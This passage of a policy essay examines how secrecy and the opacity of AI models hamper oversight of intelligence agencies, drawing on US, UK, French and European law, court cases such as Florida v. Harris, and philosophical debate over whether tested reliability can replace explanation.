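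Suppose an agency's model ranks an aid worker as a likely courier for a terrorist group, based on her travel and phone records, and an analyst wants to intercept her calls. Deeks thinks oversight should establish whether such a decision is lawful, whether it is a good one, who is responsible for it and how the government justifies it. Secrecy already makes this hard, and opacity makes it harder because the officials themselves may not know whether the woman's religion raised her ranking, or whether a mistake was the analyst's or the supplier's.

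A security clearance gives an overseer access to a secret system, but it does not make an opaque system understandable. Secrecy also blocks the usual ways of studying such a system. Outside intelligence work, researchers can test it, journalists can compare its results, and people it has wrongly classified can object. The aid worker cannot explain that she was delivering medicine, because she does not know she is being assessed. The public learned only through a leak that the NSA's courier project had labelled a reporter as a member of a terrorist group.

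### What each of them needs to know

| Who checks | What they need to know about the aid worker | How secrecy gets in the way | How opacity gets in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency lawyer | Whether the model uses data or factors that the law rules out | The supplier may withhold its training data | Nobody can list the factors |
| Judge | Whether there is good reason to suspect her | Usually only the government's side is present | The government may have a score but no reason |
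| Inspector | What happened, and who was responsible | Less than for the others, since inspectors can usually see secret files | The file does not show why the score was high |
| Legislative committee | That the agency used a model at all, and for what | Members depend on the agency to tell them | Members cannot tell whether the model caused a failure |

The agency's lawyers are not independent of it, but they can object before anyone uses the system. Faiza Patel (2025) reviews Deeks's book in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* and credits Deeks with showing in detail how the double black box hampers these lawyers. They will struggle to trace the data behind a model, especially if a private contractor trained it. In that case commercial secrecy is a further obstacle, and a government clearance does not remove it.

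For individual surveillance in the United States, the judge would sit on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret. Deeks expects the court to ask what data an AI system was trained on, what parameters it contains and how often it is wrong. Patel is not sure that it would ask unless Congress made agencies disclose these things. A judge could learn little from the parameters of a large model, which are billions of unlabelled numbers. The training data could show whether the agency had used something unlawful, but not what the model learned from it. The error rate would help the judge most, provided it was measured on cases like the aid worker's.

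Many people become surveillance targets without a judge reviewing their individual cases. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the government can intercept the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, including their messages to Americans. Patel puts the number of targets in 2024 at nearly 300,000. The court periodically reviews the programme's rules but issues no orders about particular people, so if the aid worker were a foreigner abroad, no judge would have to consider her case.

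Even so, in a 2022 opinion that EPIC quotes, the court called the FBI's problems with searching this programme's data "persistent and widespread". Reviewers could identify those problems because they could compare each search with written rules on when an agent may search for someone. A trained network's ranking has no written rule behind it, so a reviewer would need some other standard for deciding whether the aid worker belonged on the list.

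An inspector could check a random sample of the 300,000 targets. If all 300 targets in a sample were justified, the inspector could be 95% confident that fewer than 3,000 of the total were unjustified. But this works only if each file contains a reason that someone can verify. If the aid worker's file records only that a model ranked her highly, the inspector cannot tell whether targeting her was justified.

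An overseer may be unable to find out what an agency is doing, even before the opacity of its AI becomes a problem. American agencies spent years buying commercial data about people, including records of their phones' locations. According to EPIC, a report prepared for the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the agencies, found that the director's own office did not know how much data they bought, what kinds they bought or what they did with it. That office had every clearance it could need, and these questions are much simpler than why a model produced a certain ranking.

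Legislators may not learn whether analysts used AI to produce an important intelligence report, so they may not know which failures to investigate. Deeks proposes that agencies report to Congress on AI much as they do on covert action. Patel agrees that this would be an improvement but points out that existing reports concern separate events, such as a military strike or a covert operation. An AI system may run all day and produce thousands of results, and Congress would have to decide which count as events. Patel also asks whether members and their staff have the expertise to use what they receive. Deeks herself warns that members may not want to look closely, because both parties see AI as the key to competing with China.

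Patel thinks independent oversight with access to secret material is critical. The United States has such a body, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which has reviewed face recognition at airports. She thinks it would need a much wider mission and more resources to examine AI across the intelligence agencies. In January 2025 the president dismissed three of its members, which left it without a quorum.

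### American policy since 2020

The executive branch has written nearly all of its own rules for AI in national security. In 2020, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published ethical principles for the intelligence agencies and a framework to help staff apply them. The framework had a section on explainability and interpretability. EPIC objected that the principles were so general that agencies could interpret them to fit whatever they decided to do, and that the framework was only guidance, which agencies could apply at their discretion.

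President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), of October 2024, was firmer. It came with a framework that banned some uses of AI, listed "high-impact" uses that needed extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Patel adds that every year agencies had to inventory their high-impact systems and their AI oversight staff had to report to the agency's head. The inventories did not have to be public. None of these measures required an agency to explain the aid worker's ranking, but an inspector would have learned from an inventory that the ranking system existed.

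President Trump replaced NSM-25 on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds the old memorandum "and associated guidance" and directs agencies to adopt AI faster. It requires their systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines each term, but it does not mention explanation or interpretability.

| Property | Definition, in short | What it could tell an inspector in the aid worker's case |
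|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The system performs as required under given conditions | How often such rankings are wrong in tests |
| Robustness | It keeps up its performance in varied and unintended circumstances | Whether the rankings hold up in a region where nobody tested them |
| Steerability | People can shape its internal behaviour towards given objectives | Whether engineers could stop it from using religion |
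| Controllability | People can monitor its operation and outcomes and correct it | Whether anyone would notice and fix a bad ranking |

An agency could demonstrate all four properties for a model that nobody can interpret. Steerability comes closest to requiring interpretability, because its definition refers to a system's internal behaviour. Suppose engineers train the model to rank people of different religions alike, and its test rankings become equal. The inspector would still want to know whether the model had stopped using religion or had begun to use first names as a proxy. Testing more cases or looking inside the model could answer that, but the definition does not say which is necessary.

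Explanation could also return through a policy required by the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026). The memorandum gave the director of OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems 90 days, until 3 September, to issue rules for governing AI in national security systems. It describes the committee's work as centred on cybersecurity. The rules should be as consistent as appropriate with OMB's civilian memo, which encourages agencies to prefer explainable models. The defence and intelligence chiefs were to produce standard testing methods by 3 October. Neither document appears to be public as of early December 2026, but the testing methods may exist in secret form, since the memorandum allows classified versions and requires publication only "where appropriate".

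The administration's main reason for the change is speed. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* says that NSM-25 burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and made them depend on single vendors. The memorandum adds that America's competitors kept deploying AI for intelligence and war with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. On this view, accountability does not require extra procedures, because agency heads and commanders remain responsible for lawful use and answer to an elected president. The memorandum also forbids agencies to use AI for unlawful surveillance or censorship.

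EPIC replied that the memorandum gives only "lip service" to rights, because it gives agencies no steps for protecting them. It also objected to a passage on the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", since the Constitution protects many non-citizens too. The passage cannot take away anyone's constitutional rights, but it could lead staff to take less care with people such as permanent residents. EPIC's first objection is more serious for an overseer, because it is much easier to check whether an agency carried out an impact assessment than whether a director has been "responsible and accountable".

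Others judged the memorandum more favorably. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the updated military policies and the plans to hire technical staff. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, contains assessments by two former officials, Nguyen and Michael Horowitz. Horowitz, who worked on military AI policy under Biden, found more continuity than change, because Trump's memorandum, like Biden's, keeps humans responsible for what AI does. His main worry was whether anyone trusts this White House to do what its memorandum says.

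His case for continuity is strongest for the military chain of command. For someone inspecting an intelligence agency, losing NSM-25's inventories and yearly reports is a substantial change, unless the overdue policy restores them.

Under Biden, companies could volunteer their most advanced models for testing by a civilian standards body. The new approach moves testing inside the national security agencies and makes assurance a condition of the contract. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, sees this as a deliberate strategy for a government that depends on models it did not build. One advantage is that agencies can test a model on secret data that no civilian body would see. But the officials ordered to adopt AI quickly will also write the tests and, in many cases, read the results. Nguyen accepts that the executive should not bear this burden alone, and wants Congress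 to put the main safeguards into law and fund independent evaluation.

The memorandum also weakens another possible check, technology companies, which Deeks hopes might restrain the government where official overseers cannot. In July 2025, Patel thought this unlikely because the companies were pushing for more AI in national security. According to Nguyen, however, Anthropic later refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon, which wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes", declared the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors.

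NSPM-11 now requires agencies to ensure that no company can switch off or materially change a system without the government's approval. It also requires them to end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policies. Patel underestimated how far a company might go, but so far she has been right that companies would not constrain the government much. The government also has a respectable argument that a supplier has no democratic mandate to decide how an elected government uses a lawful tool. That argument depends on somebody else being able to find out whether the use is lawful.

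### Britain's right to know the reasoning

British law seems to offer the aid worker more. Under section 98 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, if MI5, MI6 or GCHQ processes someone's data and applies the results to her, she may obtain "knowledge of the reasoning underlying the processing". Unlike the right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act, this right does not depend on how serious the consequences are. *Individual rights*, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, says the right applies whether or not the processing is automated.

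Section 98 does not define "reasoning". If it means the main facts that, if different, would have changed the result, an agency could provide them by rerunning an opaque model with altered facts, as the EU's Court of Justice suggested for credit scores. If it means the steps by which the model reached its output, an agency using a large neural network could not comply.

Few people will get as far as arguing about this. An agency has to answer only if someone asks, and the aid worker has no reason to ask. The agencies' general policy is also to neither confirm nor deny that they hold data about a person. Above all, the Act's exemptions remove this right, and the others in the same part, whenever national security requires it. A certificate signed by a cabinet minister is conclusive proof that it does. Anyone directly affected may appeal to a tribunal, which can cancel the certificate only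 if the minister had no reasonable grounds for it.

MI5's certificate, which James Cleverly signed as home secretary, is published as the UK government's *Section 111 Data Protection Act 2018 Certificate of the Secretary of State*. It exempts MI5 from the limits on automated decisions and from the regulator's powers to demand information and enter premises. The certificate is confusing on section 98. Its list of exemptions omits the section, but under a proviso, data is not exempt from it if MI5 considers a request and decides that it does not need to withhold the data. The proviso would be pointless unless MI5 could otherwise refuse. MI6 has a similar certificate.

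The ICO tells agencies not to apply the exemption "in a blanket manner" and to consider the circumstances of each case. That is sound advice, but under the certificate the ICO cannot compel MI5 to show that it has done so.

Parliament has loosened the rule on automated decisions. Under section 96 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, an agency may not take a decision that significantly affects someone through "entirely automated processing", unless the law authorises it or another exception applies. Since 5 February 2026, the Act has counted a decision as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. Suppose an MI5 officer receives 200 recommendations a day, each with a button for rejecting it, and never presses the button. Section 96 would not apply, because the officer had an opportunity to reject each recommendation.

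The police have to meet a stricter test. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a police decision as automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. If a police officer approved 200 recommendations without reading them, those decisions would probably count as automated.

Since November 2025, ministers have been able to designate data processing that a police force carries out jointly with an intelligence agency, if national security requires it, so that the force follows the agencies' rules for that work. A designation lasts for up to five years, and ministers must review it annually. They must consult the Information Commissioner before issuing one. The commissioner publishes a record of each designation, but ministers can keep its text secret. If a counter-terrorism unit and MI5 ran the courier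 model together under a designation, the weaker test would apply to both.

Privacy International's *What are the dangers of Intelligence Agencies using AI tools for surveillance?* concludes that national security exemptions let agencies avoid existing safeguards, and that AI's opaque reasoning undermines those that remain. It reports significant gaps in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the main law on interception and bulk data, and says that nobody can use freedom of information law to get documents from the agencies. In an accompanying article, Privacy International says that Britain's agencies are using AI "with few guardrails or consequences", and suspects the same of most others. The UK government's *National Security Data Protection and Investigatory Powers Framework* says the same legal arrangements provide "unprecedented independent oversight".

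The government's description has some basis. Judicial commissioners, who are current or former senior judges, must approve the most intrusive warrants before they take effect. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, advised by a panel of technical experts, can inspect the agencies, including premises the data protection regulator cannot enter, and the agencies must give access to their systems.

A warrant mainly controls how an agency obtains data and who may examine it. A model can later combine lawfully held travel, phone and bank records to infer something that none of the records contained. Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023), in work for the Alan Turing Institute, proposed six factors for judging how intrusive such analysis is, including the datasets, the results, the design of the tool and whether a person inspects the data. A commissioner could apply most of these factors without understanding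 the model's weights. The commissioner could then judge how deeply the agency had looked into the aid worker's life, but not whether the model was right about her.

### What European law leaves out

The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of body uses them. The Act can therefore apply to an intelligence agency doing ordinary police work but not to a police force doing national security work. Because the exclusion covers only exclusive use, a company that sells the same face-matching product to police and to an intelligence agency must make it comply with the Act. The agency does not have to follow the Act when it uses the product for national security, but it would still get the instructions and automatic logs that the police get.

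The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still respect international law, including human rights obligations. The convention does not cover national defence.

That reference to human rights matters in practice because the European Court of Human Rights hears cases about intelligence agencies. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v the United Kingdom* (2021), it found that Britain's earlier system for intercepting communications in bulk had violated the right to privacy, partly because warrant applications did not describe the categories of "selectors" (search terms, such as email addresses, that analysts would use to pick out messages). The court also faulted the system for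 letting analysts use selectors linked to a particular person without prior authorisation inside the agency.

A judge can read a list of selectors and object to it. If an agency uses a trained network to select which messages analysts see, it has no equivalent list, and its application could describe only the network's purpose, training data and test results. The court has not said whether that description would be enough.

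### Inspectors who can open the system

Even an overseer with technical access must first find out what AI the agencies use. New Zealand's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security began with a research paper that covered AI rules in New Zealand and abroad, along with public information about how intelligence agencies use AI. The office planned to examine the country's own agencies in a second report.

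France has gone further by writing access into law. Since 2015, its intelligence services have been allowed to run algorithms on communications data, such as who contacted whom and when, to look for signs of a terrorist threat. The prime minister authorises each algorithm after hearing from a review commission, the CNCTR. Most of the commission's nine members are judges and members of parliament, and one is an expert in electronic communications.

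The commission gives its opinion on an algorithm's design and detection parameters (the signs it looks for). It then has permanent, complete and direct access to the algorithm and the data it collects, and the services must tell the commission about every change. The services do not see whose data the algorithm has flagged until the prime minister authorises them to identify the person, again after hearing from the commission. If the prime minister authorises surveillance against the commission's advice, the matter goes to France's highest administrative court, which must normally rule before the surveillance begins.

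The first authorisation lasts two months. To renew it, the services must report how many identifiers, such as phone numbers, the algorithm flagged and how relevant the results were. Suppose it flagged 400 numbers and analysts thought 12 worth pursuing. The commission can compare the running code with the version it reviewed, examine the 12 and sample the other 388. It can therefore check three things that most overseers have to take on trust: what the system looks for, whether anyone has changed it and how often its flags prove relevant.

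The commission cannot count the threats the algorithm missed, for the same reason the services cannot. The law also assumes that someone can state an algorithm's detection parameters. If a written rule flags any phone that contacts two known suspects and is then switched off for a month, the commission can ask whether that sign is sensible and whether it would also catch journalists. With a trained network, direct access would give the commission the weights. Its expert could run test cases and try the methods researchers use on language models, but would face the same limits as the researchers and could not get help from anyone without a clearance.

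## Is tested reliability enough without an explanation?

An overseer who cannot read a trained network can still count how often its flags prove right. Some philosophers think that a good enough record would justify relying on the network even if nobody ever learned how it works. Applied to security services, their argument runs as follows:

1. People reasonably rely on drugs, detection dogs and human experts whose workings they cannot explain.
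2. What makes this reasonable is a measured record of good results under conditions like those of use.
3. An opaque AI system can have a record at least as good.
4. Nothing else about machines justifies holding them to a stricter standard than people, dogs or drugs.
5. An agency may therefore rely on an opaque system that has such a record.

The conclusion doesn't specify what the agency may do when it relies on the system. Relying on it could mean believing a translation or locking someone up. Most of the dispute is about whether the argument still holds when reliance means using force.

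### Drugs and simulations

Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, calls this position reliabilism and describes it as an argument from consistency, which holds that medical AI should meet the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions. He cites the philosopher Alex John London (2019) and Durán and Jongsma (2021) as examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and nobody is sure why lithium steadies mood. Doctors accepted both drugs because they had evidence that patients got better.

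A plausible explanation can also do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it didn't. Police officers have bad theories too. *Plausible Cause* (Brennan-Marquez, 2017) quotes testimony from a New York street-stop case in which an officer said that a "furtive movement" could include changing direction or getting a little nervous. That officer could explain every stop, but the explanation was weak evidence of a crime.

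Durán and Formanek developed a general version of this argument in 2018, called *computational reliabilism*. As Müller reports, they treat a process as opaque to people who cannot survey every step of its justification. They argue that people can still be justified in trusting the result if the process is reliable. They wrote about computer simulations and listed four kinds of evidence for reliability: checks that the program computes what it should and matches real measurements, tests of whether results hold when the assumptions change, a history of successes and failures, and expert judgment.

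Establishing reliability takes much more than an accuracy figure. For software that flags possible smuggling at a border, the agency would have to show that it works as its engineers intended, that training it on slightly different records would not reverse many of its flags, that earlier versions performed well, and that smuggling experts consider the choice of data sensible. The agency could do all of this without examining the model's weights. For rare threats such as terrorist attacks, however, it would have very few past cases to use as evidence.

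The comparison with drugs is weaker than it looks. Regulators approve a drug based on how patients who took it fared compared with patients who did not. A detector's accuracy doesn't show whether using it changes how much contraband officers find or how many innocent people they search. A border agency could test this by switching the score on for randomly chosen shifts and comparing the results with those from other shifts. Patients also usually agree to take a drug and hope to benefit from it, whereas the driver has not agreed to a search, and most of its benefit goes to other people.

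### Do machines face a stricter standard than people?

Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics of opaque AI apply a double standard. People are often wrong about why they acted and make up reasons afterwards, and nobody expects an officer to explain a decision by describing his brain activity. On their view, a machine's output should be justified the way people justify their actions to each other, in terms of aims and reasons, and regulators who demand more are asking too much.

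This is a good argument against demanding a complete circuit diagram of a model before anyone may use it, but it gives much less support to an agency that can offer no reason at all. An American officer who stops someone on suspicion must be able to articulate more than a hunch. Even if an officer's hunches had proved right in 80% of 500 recorded stops, he would still have to point to something about the next person he stopped. An equal standard would require the same of an agency using a score.

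Günther and Kasirzadeh reply to Zerilli and colleagues that algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than people in some situations. One reason to think so is that a single model can replace hundreds of officers. For example, 1,000 commuters might each cross the border 200 times a year, with 1% of crossings leading to a wrongful search. If the errors come from many officers with different quirks, each commuter can expect about two wrongful searches a year. If they come from one model that always reacts to the same facts, ten commuters may be wrongly searched at all 200 crossings while the other 990 never are. The error rate is the same in both cases, but those ten people have a far stronger complaint than commuters who are each wrongly searched about twice a year.

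Scale also has advantages. An agency can rerun a model on the same case with only the nationality changed, which it cannot do with an officer, and it can correct an error at every crossing overnight. So the number of people affected is a clear reason to test machines more strictly. It is a reason to seek an explanation mainly when something has gone wrong, because engineers need to find out what the model is reacting to before they can help the ten commuters.

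### What a dog's training can justify

American courts have already decided how far a detector's record can justify a search when nobody can question the detector. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013, full text on FindLaw), a sheriff's officer, Wheetley, stopped a truck with an expired number plate, and his dog, Aldo, signalled drugs at the driver's door. Wheetley searched the truck and found none of the drugs Aldo was trained to detect, but he did find 200 pseudoephedrine pills, 8,000 matches and other ingredients for making methamphetamine. He later stopped the same driver again, Aldo alerted again, and Wheetley found nothing of interest.

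Florida's highest court held that the police needed records of how often a drug-detection dog had been wrong in the field. The US Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that if a dog misses drugs in a car, nobody searches the car, so the miss is never recorded. If a dog alerts and officers find nothing, the drugs may be well hidden, or the dog may have smelled drugs that were there earlier. The people running a controlled test, by contrast, know where the drugs are. If a genuine organisation has certified a dog after such a test, a court may presume that its alert justifies a search.

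A defendant can challenge the presumption by arguing that the certifying test was too lax, that the handler cued the dog, or that the dog was working in unfamiliar conditions. The court also refused to set a numerical standard and, as EPIC notes, rejected any "inflexible checklist". *Harris* therefore only partly supports the reliability argument. A dog's test record can justify a search without an explanation of how its nose works, but only if the defendant can challenge both the record and the particular alert at a hearing.

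The analogy works well for an airport scanner that looks for explosives. The task is narrow, staff can test the scanner by hiding samples in some bags and leaving others clean, and opening the bag settles most alarms within minutes. The analogy works badly for a score that rates how dangerous a traveller is.

A drug dog's handler can't explain the chemistry behind an alert, but he knows that the dog is reacting to the smell of drugs, and roughly where the smell is. Brennan-Marquez points out that an algorithm that only picks out a person gives officers no idea whether to search his body, his luggage or his home. Nobody can test such an algorithm by planting realistic attackers in a crowd of travellers, as Wheetley tested his dog by planting drugs in cars.

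Kagan's argument about lingering smells would also be dangerous if an agency borrowed it. Aldo probably did smell methamphetamine, since the driver cooked it at home. But an agency could claim that every innocent person its system flagged might have been a smuggler who got rid of the goods in time. If no result can count as a false alarm, the agency has no measured record with which to argue that its system is reliable.

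Even a sound test can mislead when the base rate changes. Suppose a dog finds 95% of hidden drugs and wrongly alerts to 5% of clean cars. In an exercise where half the cars contain drugs, 95% of its alerts will be right. On a road where 2% of cars contain drugs, only 28% will be right. The presumption in *Harris* does not adjust for the base rate, and a court that extended it to AI systems should make that adjustment.

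Lower courts have since considered challenges to particular alerts. In an Arkansas case described by Brennan-Marquez, the judge rejected an alert by a well-trained dog, mostly because of the sweltering heat and the novelty of the situation. Anyone at the roadside could tell that it was hot, but an officer looking at a score of 85 has no similar sign that the case is unlike those the model was tested on, unless engineers have built in a warning for unusual cases.

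### Handlers instead of users

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, takes the comparison with dogs further. Writing mainly about the military, he proposes that people who work with opaque systems should see themselves as handlers rather than users. A handler trusts a dog because he knows it well, and Wood thinks that familiarity matters more than transparency. He uses the researchers Malle and Ullman's division of trust into judging someone reliable, capable, sincere and ethical, and argues that people could judge an opaque system to be all of these except perhaps sincere.

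Under the proposal, handlers would take part in a system's training, see the data it learned from and the mistakes it made, and try to trick or break it. They would decide in the field whether to use it, and help investigate and retrain it after a failure. Wood compares an agency that buys a finished system with someone who buys a trained dog and expects it to obey. He also argues that making the handler responsible for the outcome closes the "responsibility gap", the worry that nobody answers for what an autonomous machine does.

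An agency could do some of this now. Officers who had spent a month trying to fool a face-matching system would know more about its weaknesses than officers who had read the manual. But if 1,000 border officers trained with their scoring system for four hours a week, as Wheetley and Aldo did together, it would take 208,000 hours a year, or more than 100 full-time jobs.

Familiarity probably wouldn't give the officers a feel for the system either. A handler can see when a dog is tired or distracted, and weekly exercises with known answers teach the handler what the signs mean. A score of 85 looks the same whether it is right or wrong. If the supplier then updates the model, the officers are in effect working with a new system. Wood bases his claim about gut feelings on analogies with pilots and pet owners, and he accepts that only research on real teams can show whether explanations improve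 or weaken those feelings. Familiarity with a system that is nearly always right could also make automation bias worse.

Wood himself lists several ways in which the analogy fails. One dog's mistake doesn't affect other dogs, while a fault in a networked AI system can spread to every platform that runs it. Dogs fail because of fear or frenzy, and AI systems because of programming errors, bad data or deliberate interference. A dog's mistake usually comes from the situation, while a machine's often points to a wider fault. Handlers may also grow too attached. He cites a bomb disposal soldier who brought in a wrecked robot in tears and asked whether the repair shop could fix "Scooby-Doo".

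It is fair to blame a handler for a system's failure only if he sent it in despite warning signs he could have recognised. Otherwise, naming him as responsible gives the public someone to punish but does not prevent the next failure. An agency that calls its officers handlers without giving them the training Wood describes would be shifting blame onto them.

### Does a search need a plausible account?

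Berman (2020), in *Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data*, asks whether police may search a car because a model known to be 80% accurate predicts that it is carrying drugs. She writes that courts have consistently found such statistical evidence too general to justify suspicion of an individual when people rather than algorithms have produced it. Yet 80% would seem to be more than enough on an ordinary reading of "probable cause", the standard American police must meet for most searches.

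Brennan-Marquez argues that the standard for a warrant was never numerical. He imagines a "Contraband Detector" that uses more than 100 variables to list the addresses of homes likely to contain illegal weapons. It is right 80% of the time, but nobody knows which variables mattered for a given address. He thinks a judge should refuse a warrant if the police can cite only that success rate, because they must be able to explain why the facts suggest a crime. The judge can then weigh their explanation against the best innocent one.

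Brennan-Marquez finds this pattern in the Supreme Court's decisions. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller said that a young man in a plaid shirt at a bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers frisked him based only on the call and found a gun. The court still held the search unlawful, because the officers had nothing to suggest that this caller was telling the truth. Brennan-Marquez doubts the result would have changed if figures had shown that 60% of such tips were accurate.

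*United States v. Sokolow* (1989) concerned a man whom agents stopped after he flew from Honolulu to Miami and back, spending more than 20 hours in the air for a stay of about two days. He had checked no luggage, seemed nervous, appeared to be using a false name, and had paid $2,100 for tickets from a roll of twenty-dollar bills. The court accepted that each fact could be innocent but found the combination suspicious. During argument, one justice asked about someone who made the same trip on the weekend of the Super Bowl and so had an obvious reason for a short visit. That question depends on knowing which facts made the trip look suspicious, so nobody could ask it about a score given without reasons.

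Several legal scholars think there is no real distinction between explanation and statistical prediction, because all evidence rests on generalisations. An officer who says that a weaving car suggests a drunk driver is relying on a rough statistic about why cars weave. These scholars would judge a method by how often it picks out guilty people, so they argue that an accurate algorithm would be an improvement on officers' hunches. Brennan-Marquez accepts that all evidence may be statistical but replies that an explanation, unlike a prediction, accounts for the facts and can be compared with rival accounts.

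Explanations can also make searches more accurate. Suppose the detector produces 100 addresses, 20 of them wrong, and a judge who sees reasons rejects ten of the wrong ones and five of the right ones. Then 75 of the 85 remaining searches, or 88%, will find weapons. A defender of the detector can reply that a better one would already account for whatever the judge noticed. But greater accuracy would not settle the dispute, because Brennan-Marquez thinks judges also protect other values, such as limits on which facts the state may use. If the detector reached its 80% success rate partly by counting visits to a mosque, a judge who knew only that rate would have approved searches based on religion.

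In *A Mild Defense of Our New Machine Overlords*, Selbst (2017) sees merit in this account of probable cause but argues that the imaginary device hides flaws in the reasoning about machines. The device is an extreme example. A real agency could list the data its system used and rerun the case with some facts changed, which would give a judge something to question.

*J.L.* also suggests what police could do with an opaque hit. The court held that police must test an anonymous tip by observation before it can justify a stop. Officers could likewise investigate the address the detector gives them and ask for a warrant only if they find something they can describe. The system would then save them a great deal of searching without being their reason for seeking the warrant.

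### Contesting a decision and planning around it

People subject to a security system's decisions have their own interest in an explanation. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh grounds this interest in *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to influence the rules one lives under, plan how to comply with them, and get mistakes corrected. She argues that people are entitled to this in institutions that are hierarchical and that they cannot avoid, which plainly include police forces and border agencies.

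The right she describes covers the general rules, the reasons for them and what people can usually do to get a different result, but not how a system produced a particular output. She gives the example of an Australian system that looked for welfare fraud by spreading people's yearly income evenly over the year, and so sent false debt notices to people with seasonal work. Once the general method became public, they could show that they owed nothing without learning how the system had processed their own files.

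Vredenburgh argues that such explanations are feasible because engineers can approximate a complex model with a simpler one that has explicit rules. That is too optimistic if the simpler model misrepresents the complex one in the cases people dispute. She recognises this problem, and her answer depends on what is at stake. She would rule out opaque methods altogether where a process imposes serious harms and people have no chance to understand how to comply. She also wants the state to provide free experts to help people use the explanations they get. In secret cases, these experts would need security clearances.

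The argument that people need explanations in order to plan is weaker at a border than in a welfare office. A driver needs to know that smuggling is illegal so she can avoid punishment, but she doesn't need to know how to avoid a search, and that knowledge would help smugglers. The argument that people need explanations in order to contest mistakes still holds. Suppose a system selects 100 people for detention and is right about 95 of them. The five innocent people face the same evidence as the guilty, which is that the system is right 95% of the time. They can't rebut this evidence because it contains no claim about them that could be false.

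Some scholars doubt that a right to an explanation is the remedy. In *No Right to an Explanation*, as summarised by MINT, a philosophy research group, Karlan and Kugelberg argue that a general right would often be unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted. Elanor Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can yield the kind of explanation people want and recommends judging them by their outcomes. Outcomes are the right test of whether a system treats two nationalities alike, but they cannot help one of the five, who accepts that the system is good on average and says it is wrong about her.

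Seth Lazar adds a public interest to the private one. In a paper described on MINT's website, he argues that those who govern must exercise their power in a way that people can widely know about and challenge. Even a voter who will never be detained has an interest in this. An agency that explained itself only to the detainee would not satisfy that interest, and a secret service can at best satisfy it in part, through overseers who act for the public.

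### Explaining decisions instead of tools

Scott Robbins argued in 2019 that the demand for explainable AI is misdirected. In his view, a decision needs an explanation because of the harm it may do, whether a person or a machine makes it. Nobody needs to know why a model translated a word as "wedding", but police who jail a man owe him a reason, however they came to suspect him.

When an agency delegates to a system, it should ask whether someone could justify the decision without appealing to the system. If so, it doesn't matter how opaque the system is. If an opaque output is the only support for a decision that needs a reason, the agency has delegated too much. This fits Müller's view that the people who use a system must be able to explain what they decide.

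A tool can in effect make a decision that somebody else signs, as in the *SCHUFA* credit-scoring case, so the line between advising and deciding is harder to draw in practice than on paper. The tool is still in effect deciding if an officer follows its score and adds "seemed nervous" to the form. An agency can test for this by hiding the score from some officers and checking whether they choose the same people, for the same reasons, as officers who see it.

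Robbins also argues that explainable AI would defeat its own purpose, because an explanation is useful only to someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable, and anyone who knows that could write ordinary software instead. This goes too far, because a border agency may know that past offences and unusual routes are acceptable considerations without knowing how much weight each deserves. A short points score learned from past searches would supply the weights and still be readable.

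### What it costs to refuse

Refusing an opaque system can also hurt people. If the system would have prevented an attack that the agency's other methods missed, the harm to the victims is as real as the harm to someone wrongly detained. Some work is also too large for people to do without machines. Blanchard and Taddeo quote a director of the American agency that analyses satellite images, who said that examining its next 20 years of imagery by hand would take eight million analysts.

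Innocent travellers can benefit as well. Suppose officers choosing by instinct find contraband in 3% of their searches, and using an opaque score raises this to 6%. To catch 90 smugglers, they would need 1,500 searches instead of 3,000, so 1,500 fewer innocent people would be searched. A rule against opaque systems would prevent that reduction.

A high accuracy figure is not enough, however, to show that refusing to use an opaque system would lead to more deaths. To show that, the agency has to compare the system with the best alternative it could use, including an interpretable model and more investigators for the same money. It has to count only what the system adds, which excludes any plot that an informant had already reported. It also has to weigh the extra false accusations against the extra attacks stopped.

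Attack figures will rarely show whether a system works. Suppose a country suffers two attacks a year on average and a new system would halve that. Even without the system, 41% of years would have one attack or none. The agency would need about ten years of figures to have a good chance of telling the improvement from luck, even if nothing else changed.

A comparison of leads is more practical. The agency could have the opaque system and an interpretable one rank the same incoming leads, then give investigators the top of each list without telling them which system chose which leads. If 30 in 100 of the opaque system's leads prove serious, against 27 in 100 of the interpretable system's, refusing the opaque system means finding three fewer serious leads per 100 investigations. With only 100 leads from each list, a gap of that size could easily be chance. The agency would need about 3,500 from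 each to be reasonably sure of detecting it. An agency that has never run such a comparison does not know whether refusing the opaque system is dangerous.

### Three tasks compared

Blanchard and Taddeo sort the uses of AI in intelligence analysis into three groups: automating work such as translation, filtering and flagging material, and analysing behaviour to make predictions about people. The arguments apply very differently to each group.

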